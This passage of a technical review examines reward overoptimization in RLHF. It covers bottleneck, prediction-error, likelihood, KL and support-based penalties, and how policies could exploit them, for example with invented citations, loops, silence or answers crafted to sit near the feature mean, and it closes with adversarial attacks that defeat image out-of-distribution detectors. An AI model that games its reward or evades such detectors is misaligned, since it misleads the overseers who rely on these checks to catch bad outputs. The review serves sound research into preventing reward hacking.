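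(m² + t² − 1)/2 − log t

A feature with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 for every text incurs no penalty, but its value is pure noise. A feature with a mean of 2 and an SD of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. Training therefore favors keeping information about the text only if it helps predict which answers people prefer. This design is called an *information bottleneck*.

The researchers trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters from four model families and asked GPT-4 to label outputs that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. On all 15 datasets, the labelled outputs were clear outliers in the compressed features, while the trained policies' other outputs stayed close to the reference policy's. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups, but they overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance.

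Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs, and the researchers conclude that their penalty works only with compressed features. Zhang and colleagues had more success with an ordinary reward model, whose feature-based uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. These findings are compatible because a measure can track a policy's average error during training without identifying which individual outputs are bad.

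### The bottleneck penalty and pessimism

The penalized reward is r − γD, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's outputs in the compressed features. The researchers recommend γ = 0.1. They also show that the penalty follows from pessimism about the reward model if the reward is linear in the features, r = θᵀs. Suppose training gives an estimate θ̂ and the true weights lie somewhere in the region

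(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any weights in this region give to s is

θ̂ᵀs − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

Measuring s from the mean μ instead of from zero turns the deduction into a multiple of D. The result is close to the uncertainty estimate of Zhang and colleagues, but the derivation assumes that the rated answers come from the same distribution as the reference policy's outputs. In the experiments, the rated answers came from Anthropic's preference datasets, while the reference policies were trained on shared chatbot conversations. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near the reference policy's outputs, where the reward model may not be reliable.

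The penalty can also fail under optimization pressure if the reward is linear. In the direction where the reward rises fastest, each unit of Mahalanobis distance from the mean adds reward equal to one SD of the familiar outputs' rewards. If that SD is 1 and γ is 0.1, each unit adds 1 to the reward and the penalty subtracts only 0.1, so moving further always raises the penalized reward, as making summaries longer did under the SD penalty. InfoRM computes the reward with a nonlinear network, so its reward may level off far from the mean, but the penalty does not guarantee this.

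### Results in reinforcement learning

The researchers trained every policy on InfoRM's rewards with PPO for one epoch, using equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers. The table gives the bottleneck penalty's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of prompts.

| Policy | Against no penalty: helpfulness | Against no penalty: harmlessness | Against a KL penalty: helpfulness | Against a KL penalty: harmlessness |
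|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |

On helpfulness, InfoRM without any penalty showed no late decline, so the bottleneck penalty had little to correct. The bottleneck penalty far outperformed the KL penalty mostly because the KL penalty limited how much the policy could improve. On harmlessness, performance without a penalty fell late in training. The bottleneck penalty prevented most of that decline, but a KL penalty did nearly as well.

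The share of outliers also stayed low throughout training with the bottleneck penalty, which is expected because the penalty targets outliers directly. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, but its labels for hacked outputs cover only three obvious faults, so a fluent answer with an invented fact would count as normal.

### Prediction error as a penalty

Mahalanobis distance treats familiar vectors as a single cloud around their mean. If helpful answers and refusals form two clusters, the empty space between them counts as highly familiar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid this assumption by training a second network to recognize familiar outputs.

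They take the features from the tenth layer of a frozen reward model and train a *predictor* network to reproduce them from the same text. The predictor sees only typical outputs, so its predictions should be worse for text of other kinds. Its squared error is the penalty:

u(x, y) = ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The idea comes from exploration methods in reinforcement learning that give an agent a bonus, often called curiosity, for reaching situations that a predictor handles badly. Yu and colleagues turn this bonus into a penalty and call the result caution.

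A more accurate predictor can make the penalty less effective. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the reconstruction error of simpler ones on typical outputs (0.13, compared with 0.24–0.28), but best-of-n with them reached a lower final accuracy (78.4–80.2%, compared with 81.3–82.2%). The proposed explanation is that a powerful predictor also reconstructs the features of unfamiliar text.

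In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. The predictor was trained on at most 5,000 of the same model's answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

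| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With 512 samples on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points, from 71.5% to 81.1%. Choosing the most predictable answer without using the reward gives 8.8 of those points, and the reward model's scores add only the other 0.8.

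On BigBench-Hard, choosing among 512 answers by the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy, and adding the reward lowered it to 11.0%, so the penalty did not outweigh the reward model's errors. The combined score's accuracy fell 7.5 points from the best n to n = 512. This is overoptimization of a penalized reward, and it appeared at a KL divergence of at most 5.24 nats. Larger searches increasingly found wrong answers with high enough rewards and low enough penalties to be selected.

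The predictor was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, so on BigBench-Hard it favoured the answers that most resembled them. The 22.1% therefore doesn't mean that the penalty can identify correct reasoning. Familiarity alone would not be a good general objective either. If a policy's typical answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples makes the most typical answer easier to find but no more likely to be right, and an excellent answer may be rejected because it is rare.

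Part of the benefit probably comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to be on a marked line. In one example, about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that line first out of 1,000. With the penalty, the answer fell to 996th. In another example, a short, correct answer with the line rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easy problems are correct but badly formatted, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple check for the marked line might have achieved part of the gain.

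### Choosing the weight and the features

Yu and colleagues standardized the rewards and penalties and varied the weight λ from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). They repeated the test using a target network with random weights, the usual choice in curiosity methods. The table gives GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 in this test, which differs slightly from the main experiment.

| λ | Reward-model features | Random features |
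|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

If λ = 0.8 means four parts penalty to one part reward, the best setting on GSM8K already depended mostly on familiarity. The reward model was worse on BigBench-Hard, and the results there suggest that giving the penalty even more weight would have been better. A developer without correct answers to check against would not know how far to raise λ.

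With random features, the best accuracy at any n never exceeded the reward model's own 78.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that prediction error helps only if the features represent something relevant to the task. This is a problem because the features that worked came from the same reward model whose errors the penalty is meant to catch.

Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that outputs are normally distributed vectors, that both rewards are linear, and that the reward model errs only in directions absent from the predictor's training data. Training never adjusts the predictor in those directions, so its error there measures how far an output extends into them. Under suitable conditions, the penalized choice then falls short of the best available output by a bounded amount, however many samples there are.

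If the reward model's error varies as much as the true reward does, best-of-n without the penalty obtains 71% of the achievable gain. But the unpenalized choice keeps improving with more samples, so the theory does not reproduce the decline seen in the experiments. It also does not cover errors in familiar directions, where the penalty is zero.

### What the features leave out

Training does little to make a network represent differences that do not help with its task. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily.

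They also tested four larger classifiers by training a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, a method no real detector could use. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, which suggests a better distance formula would not have solved the problem.

A detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs may still fail to predict the model's errors, and predicting errors matters more for reward learning. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based detectors were better than confidence-based ones at spotting unfamiliar images but worse at predicting when the network's diagnosis was wrong.

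In a reward model, the same loss of information could keep a flaw in an answer from affecting either the reward or the penalty. Suppose the model has a feature for the number of citations in an answer but none for whether the cited papers exist. Familiar answers have two citations on average, with an SD of 1, and each citation adds 0.5 to the reward. An answer with four citations then gains 1.0 in reward over the average familiar answer and, if it is otherwise typical, loses 0.2 to a distance penalty with γ = 0.1. Both amounts are the same whether the citations are real or invented, so training will favour invented ones if they are easier to write.

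Compressing the features could make this better or worse. Discarding a detail that has no effect on the reward gives the policy no new incentive, because changing that detail doesn't increase the reward. But if raters rarely check citations, distinguishing real citations from invented ones does little to help the reward model predict their preferences, and the bottleneck penalizes keeping that distinction.

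Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on reward error that has a separate term for the part of the true reward that a linear function of the features cannot express. They treat this term as constant and leave it out of the penalty. For answers with invented citations, the omitted part could be most of the error.

Researchers have observed that the features of cats and dogs overlap, and that ordinary reward-model features do not reliably identify hacked outputs. Yu and colleagues also observed overoptimization of a penalized reward on BigBench-Hard, but did not establish whether shared features caused it. The claim that a trained policy will find and exploit texts with nearly the same features as good answers is an inference from these results.

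### Selecting from a fixed policy and training against the penalty

The caution experiments use only best-of-n sampling from a fixed policy, and 512 samples rarely include an answer that the policy almost never writes. Training against the penalty could make such answers common, but Yu and colleagues did not try it, so it is unclear from their results whether the penalty would fail under training, or how quickly.

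Some attacks on image detectors use the detector's gradients to change pixels directly. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has less information, because it receives only scores for texts it has already written. Freezing the reward model also blocks one route that Wong and colleagues observed when their probe read the policy's own activations, which the policy can change. The policy cannot change how a frozen reward model represents a given text, so it has to write something different to lower the penalty.

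The bottleneck experiments trained policies against a feature penalty, and win rates judged by GPT-4 did not collapse late in training. The runs lasted one epoch, with answers of up to 512 tokens, and there was no gold reward model to measure true quality. The results support the penalty for that amount of training but do not test longer optimization.

With longer training, a policy might also learn to exploit the penalty by writing answers whose vectors lie unusually close to the mean. In 128 dimensions, ordinary familiar answers have a distance of about 11.3, so at γ = 0.1 each loses about 1.1 points, most of which the policy could recover this way. Answers near the mean could be bland or formulaic, yet they would get a lower penalty than almost any answer the reference policy wrote. The researchers' outlier test flags only large distances, so it would miss them.

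## Base-model likelihood as a novelty penalty, and the degenerate text it favours

A reward model's features can leave out any detail that doesn't help to predict preferences. A language model has to predict every token, so the probability it gives to an answer depends on the whole text. This makes improbability an attractive measure of novelty. The penalty usually comes from a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict ordinary text:

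u(x, y) = −log p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the base model's probability of answer y given prompt x. The penalty is the answer's *surprise* in nats, which is the sum of its tokens' surprises.

The penalty works well against gibberish. Tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average surprise of at least log 50,000, or 10.8 nats, under any model. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of about 2.5 nats per token for human text under GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Random strings therefore receive, on average, at least four times the penalty of human text of the same length.

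The base-model likelihood penalty also ranks familiar answers against each other, and training favours the one with the highest likelihood. That answer is often empty, repetitive or copied from the prompt.

### Most probable and typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs about once in 37,600 attempts. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, so together they account for 13% of attempts.

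Information theory describes the sequences that actually occur with the *typical set*. The entropy H of a toss is its average surprise, which for this coin is 0.325 nats. A sequence of n tosses belongs to the typical set if its surprise per toss is close to H:

| −(1/n) · log p(sequence) − H | ≤ ε

For any fixed ε above zero, the probability that a sequence falls in this set approaches 1 as n grows, by the law of large numbers. With ε = 0.15 and 100 tosses, the set contains every sequence with 4 to 16 tails, and 97% of attempts produce one of these sequences. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of only 0.105 nats per toss, which is 0.22 below the entropy, so it lies outside the set.

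A fair coin has no such gap, because all its sequences are equally probable and all are typical. Language is more like the biased coin, since some words are much easier to predict than others. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses a coin with the same bias to explain why sampling almost never produces a language model's most probable text. Even if the most likely word had a probability of 0.45 at every step, sampling would pick it seven times in a row only about once in 270 attempts.

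A likelihood penalty pushes the policy towards an output that sampling from the base model would almost never produce. Such an atypical output isn't necessarily bad, but the model's good behaviour when sampled is evidence about its typical outputs, so it gives a developer little reason to expect this one to be good.

### What searches for probable text found

The simplest way to look for probable text is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from the web for up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times, in 73.66% of cases. The rate was 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for ordinary sampling from the same model. The greedy text averaged about 0.4 nats of surprise per token. Over 200 tokens, its total surprise was 422 nats lower than that of human text. Even at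 λ = 0.01, the penalty would therefore favour the greedy text by 4.2 points of reward.

Loops are probable because they reinforce themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase, even a random one, becomes more probable each time it recurs. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), repeating a sentence once makes further repetition more likely in over 90% of cases. Once a policy has started a loop, the likelihood penalty for continuing it therefore shrinks with each repetition.

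*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) measured the same problem in another model. Repeats made up 43% of the short word sequences in the model's greedy output, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most probable text, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable outputs. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation less probable than a finished one. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. Translation quality on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with a standard approximate search to 2.1 with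 the exact search. The approximate search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and these misses kept its translations usable.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most probable answer to 1,000 prompts. They tested LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers had trained to follow instructions. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Many of the non-empty answers were also useless. LLaMA often repeated the prompt, Guanaco often copied part of it, and Alpaca produced a placeholder for "no output" on 46 prompts.

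### Whether better models solve the problem

Welleck and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the standard training objective, because repetition fell when they trained a model to make repeated tokens less probable. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, point to repetition in the training data, which their models amplified more than tenfold. In their tests, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca's instruction data cut the share of repeated word pairs in its greedy text from 48% to 15%. Both explanations suggest that better training could largely remove the problem.

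Yoshida and colleagues argue that degenerate text can be the most probable output even of a perfect model. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten useless texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a useless text is the most probable output if the fraction of bad examples exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. A model that has learned this distribution exactly almost never produces a useless text when sampled, but a search for the most probable output always returns one.

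The argument depends on how many good answers a prompt has. If a sentence has only 20 good translations, bad examples must make up a third of the data before one of the ten useless texts becomes the most probable. This fits the searches on LLaMA, where most of the prompts whose most probable answer wasn't empty were requests for a single fact. A likelihood penalty should therefore do less harm on factual questions than on requests for essays or advice.

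These experiments used models that are now old. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading chat models have largely stopped looping, even with greedy decoding. Open reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, still looped. Their developers generally recommend fairly random sampling to avoid this. At low randomness, even with a standard repetition penalty, up to about 4% of outputs from QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still looped. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, also treats loops as a current problem and not merely a fault of decoding.

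Chat models have improved under greedy decoding, which doesn't search for the most probable whole answer. The improvement is also in the chat models themselves, while a base-model penalty uses the base model's probabilities. Empty answers were the most probable less often for Guanaco than for LLaMA, which suggests that a developer would do better to take the likelihood from an instruction-tuned model, although an empty answer would still be the most probable for 7.7% of prompts.

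### The same failure with images

Image models do not always give the highest likelihood to familiar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. The house-number pictures have less varied pixel values, which makes them easier to predict, much as repetition makes text easier to predict.

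*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) also shows that the likelihood of continuous data is a density, whose value depends on how one encodes the data. Suppose a detector looks only at an image's average brightness. If a developer replaces each brightness with its percentile among familiar images, no information is lost, but every value now has the same density, so density no longer identifies unusual images. The same problem affects densities that a developer fits to a network's feature vectors, but it doesn't apply directly to text, because a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and a one-to-one change of encoding leaves that probability unchanged.

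### A likelihood penalty and a KL penalty

The KL term in the usual training objective also contains the log-likelihood of the policy's answers, so it is easy to confuse with a likelihood penalty. A policy trained with only a likelihood penalty maximizes

E[r(x, y) + λ · log p(y|x)]

For each prompt, this objective is an average of fixed scores, weighted by the probability the policy gives each answer. The average is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring answer, so the best policy gives the same answer every time unless several answers tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for reward alone and notes that it holds even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Adding log p to the reward changes which answer scores highest, but the policy still collapses onto that answer.

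The KL term has a second part. Taking the reference policy as the base model, so that p = π_ref,

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E[log π_ref(y|x)] + β · H(π)

where H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] is the entropy of the policy's answers. The first part favours probable answers, and the second favours variety. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, use the same split in a study of training objectives, and point out that the first part alone leads to a model that always produces the single most probable text.

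The biased coin shows how log-likelihood and entropy combine in the KL divergence. Suppose the coin is the reference policy and every sequence of 100 tosses has the same reward. A policy that always writes "heads" has an average log-likelihood of −10.5 under the reference and an entropy of 0, so its KL divergence is 10.5 nats. A policy that matches the coin's distribution has a lower average log-likelihood of −32.5, but its entropy is 32.5, so its KL divergence is zero. The first policy therefore does better under the likelihood penalty, and the second does better under the KL penalty.

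Some developers might use both penalties together. The best policy is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The larger exponent increases the advantage of answers that were already probable. If λ = β and all rewards are equal, the policy writes heads on 98.8% of tosses instead of 90%. The all-heads sequence then makes up 29% of its outputs, compared with 0.003% for the coin. In language, the same change would favour empty answers and loops even if the reward model never overrated them.

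### What a KL penalty still permits

A KL penalty doesn't favour degenerate text by itself, but it may do little to prevent it once the reward does. Suppose the reference policy behaves as a mixture, in which a behaviour B has a share w. It then gives every sequence at least w times the probability that B gives it. A policy that always follows B therefore has a KL divergence of at most

log(1/w)

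This limit doesn't depend on how long the policy follows B. At w = 1/22,000, it is 10 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that we should expect such mixtures from a good imitator. Suppose a reference policy has learned by Bayesian inference to predict how trustworthy people behave. In a situation unlike any in its data, it still assigns some probability to these people starting to behave in a new way. If a computer program for the new behaviour is Δ bits longer than one for the old behaviour, the imitator's prior gives the new program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. Data from before the change can't lower this ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. Switching to the new behaviour therefore adds at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence.

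Their theorem applies this to an optimizer. If short programs can describe the reward and some event, then once that event first occurs, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. This holds even if the people in the data would never act that way. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

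They also trained a language model to see whether something similar happens in practice. The policy played a teacher talking to a student, and a small classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, a large open base model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference could not exceed a fixed limit over each 256-token conversation, instead of choosing a penalty weight.

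With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silent turns used up much of the KL limit, but after them the reference policy also predicted silence, so further silence added little KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also moved towards silence but could not maintain it as reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 88.7% with the 20-nat ones.

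Silence and loops both add little KL divergence because a language model expects a pattern to continue once it has started. Average KL divergence per token can hide this. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without changing the limit on total KL divergence, the average necessarily fell, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They recommend that developers look at the total.

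Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in such a situation. If so, the 10-nat policies were further from human conversation than from the base model's imitation of it. The experiment supports the claim that simple patterns incur little penalty, but not the whole theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, the reward was crude, and the paper reports only six successful training runs. Silence was also simple regardless of the reward, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward.

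### Correcting the likelihood penalty

Several corrections remove the worst incentives of a likelihood penalty. The table applies the plain penalty and two of these corrections to invented answers. The good answer has 200 tokens, with an average surprise of 2.5 nats each. The empty answer is only an end marker, with a probability of one in 10,000. In the loop, the first 20 tokens have a surprise of 2.5 nats each, and the rest have 0.05 nats each. The copied prompt has a total probability of one in a billion.

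| Answer | Total surprise | Surprise per token | Distance from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 500 | 2.5 | **0** |
| Empty answer | **9.2** | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Loop | 59 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Copied prompt | 21 | **0.10** | 2.4 |
| Fluent answer with an invented fact | 500 | 2.5 | **0** |

*Length normalization* divides the surprise by the number of tokens. This makes the empty answer unattractive, but the copied prompt and the loop now score far better than the good answer. Extending the loop lowers its average surprise further. Yoshida and colleagues also point out that copying still scores well under length normalization, because a copied prompt can be as long as a real answer.

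Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalization with exact search on about half of their sentences. The translations were roughly the right length and scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 27.2 without normalization. An approximate search without normalization still did slightly better, at 37.0. They also tried a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence, but many of the most probable translations were then only a little longer than the minimum, so the rule had replaced one failure with a similar one.

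Yoshida and colleagues had more success by searching for the most probable output of an exact length. With up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. High probability is therefore not harmful in itself if something else excludes the degenerate answers. But exact search required too much computation for longer outputs, so the result doesn't show that 200-token outputs would avoid loops.

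Penalties on repetition can fail in a similar way. A frequency penalty makes each token less probable every time it appears. When Ginart and colleagues applied one to QwQ-32B, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another. They designed a penalty that instead targets longer repeated sequences within the last few hundred tokens, and it almost eliminated loops without lowering scores on science and mathematics questions. They used it only while generating text, so no policy had been trained against it.

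A *two-sided typicality test* penalizes surprise that is either too high or too low, as in the table's last column, so it rejects the empty answer, the loop and the copied prompt. Aboulalaâ describes a related decoding rule, typical sampling, which at each step keeps only tokens whose surprise is close to the entropy of the model's prediction.

But bad text can still have the expected average surprise. Ninety heads followed by ten tails has exactly the same probability as any other sequence of a hundred tosses with ten tails, so it passes the test even though it looks nothing like ordinary tosses. A policy could similarly raise a loop's average surprise by inserting rare words. Testing each token separately would catch those insertions, but it would miss a fluent answer with an invented fact, because its tokens can all be about as predictable as those of a true answer. The average test also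 penalizes good answers that are unusually plain or original.

A *likelihood ratio* compares two language models:

log p_rated(y|x) − log p_base(y|x)

The first model was trained on the answers that raters compared, and the second, the base model, on general text. Both assign high likelihood to a repetitive loop, so much of the loop's advantage cancels in the ratio. The log ratio is, up to a constant, the log odds that an answer came from the rated data rather than the base model. Maximizing it favours the features that most distinguish rated answers from the base model's text. If a polite closing phrase is 100 times as common in rated answers, using it adds 4.6 nats to the log ratio without improving the answer. Capping the ratio at the level of ordinary rated answers would remove the incentive to exaggerate these features, but a bad answer could still reach the cap by using enough such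 phrases.

### Penalizing only unsupported tokens

Another approach sets the penalty to zero for all sufficiently familiar text, so the policy gains nothing by making that text even more predictable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for each token. The method trains one network to predict both the reward and the next token in the reward model's training data. A token is *supported* if the data's distribution gives it a probability above zero in that context. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a small cut-off.

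Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each token, the total reward the policy can expect after writing it. The BSPO method replaces the value of unsupported tokens with the lowest possible value and leaves the reward for supported tokens unchanged. It treats all supported tokens the same, however probable they are, which removes the incentive to produce empty answers and loops.

The researchers tested whether support predicts the reward model's errors. They paired answers from RLHF training with answers from the initial model and used a larger gold model as the judge. The reward model chose the better answer in 75.91% of pairs when the answers were supported and in 58.10% when they contained unsupported tokens. Part of this difference may reflect optimization pressure, because unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

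They then trained Alpaca-7B against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising at all three sizes, while most other methods, including ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where a KL penalty failed to prevent it. The number of unsupported tokens stayed low, as expected, since BSPO penalizes them. The gold model used for evaluation had also labelled the reward models' training data, as in most such experiments.

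A supported answer can still be bad. Once a repetitive loop has started, each next token is highly probable, so every token in it may count as supported. The tokens of a fluent invented fact may all count as supported too. An answer can also accumulate many improbable tokens that each stay above the cut-off. If the cut-off were a probability of one in 10,000, a 200-token answer could have a total surprise of up to 1,842 nats without a single unsupported token, while human text of that length averages about 500. BSPO doesn't itself encourage such answers, but it doesn't penalize them if the reward model overrates them.

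Dai and colleagues prove that their method improves until it reaches the best supported policy. "Best" is measured by the proxy reward, so the guarantee doesn't exclude overoptimization among supported answers. The reward model still misranked about a quarter of supported pairs. They say they assume a well-trained reward model, and that prompts unlike those in its data need further study because such prompts may have no supported answers.

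Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter version of the same idea. They keep every model of the trusted people that remains plausible given the data, and build a pessimistic reference that gives each action the lowest probability any of these models assigns. If one plausible model gives repeated silence a probability of zero, a policy with finite KL divergence from this reference can never choose it. When the correct model is among those kept, a policy's KL divergence from the reference is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted people, so limiting the first also limits the second.

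The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the policy uses the remainder to ask a person for help. This approach would still allow mistakes that the trusted people might make, and nobody has a practical way to compute the full set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set, but they hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

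## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors in image classification

Researchers have been deliberately trying to defeat image detectors for about a decade, but few have tried this with an uncertainty or novelty penalty for language-model outputs. Several of the detectors they attacked closely resemble the penalties in reward learning, including those based on Mahalanobis distance in a network's features, density estimates, and disagreement between randomized copies of a network. Most of these detectors recognize ordinary unfamiliar images well but fail almost completely once someone searches for images that fool them.

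### The attacker's problem

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed classes. CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, has ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks, in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The detector should reject pictures of anything else, such as handwritten digits. It computes a score g(x) for how unfamiliar an image x is, and rejects the image if the score is above a threshold τ. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define an attack as a search for a small change δ to an unfamiliar image such that

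g(x + δ) ≤ τ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the usual bound of ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps, which people barely notice. A handwritten digit still looks like a digit after such a change, so a detector that accepts it has made a mistake.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the detector's score, then returns any value that has passed the bound to the bound.

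Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by 8/255 moves the detector's score by 0.01, up or down. If the attacker changes every value in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.55. If the attacker chooses the right direction for every value, the score moves by 30.7, 55 times as far. A detector can therefore tolerate random noise well and still be easy to attack.

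An attacker can also alter familiar images so that the detector rejects them. Many studies report AUROC with both kinds of image altered, a harder test for the detector. A policy in reward learning can gain by making bad outputs look familiar but not by making good outputs look unfamiliar, so the results with only unfamiliar images altered are the closer comparison. In either test, the AUROC can fall far below the 50% expected from random guessing. At 0%, the detector rates every altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one.

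### Ten detectors of altered images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied detectors with a slightly different purpose, which is to find adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The attacker's task resembles a policy's task under a penalty, because the same image has to fool both a classifier and a detector.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some of their attacks ignored the detector, some used full knowledge of it, and others used only knowledge of how it was trained. With full knowledge, they defeated all ten.

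One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the eleven-class network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than before. The attack also worked without access to the network's parameters. They trained their own copy on different data and attacked that, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

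Another detector was a separate network, which Carlini and Wagner merged with the classifier into a single function. This function returned "altered" if the detector flagged the input and the classifier's answer otherwise. They then attacked the merged function, again with complete success. In reward learning, the developer does the merging by training the policy on a single number, r − λu, which combines the reward with the uncertainty penalty.

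A third detector measured how densely familiar images clustered around a new image in the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of altered images had a higher density than their originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. This may be because an attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong class also moves the image's features towards typical examples of that class. An answer that a reward model overrates could similarly have features typical of good answers.

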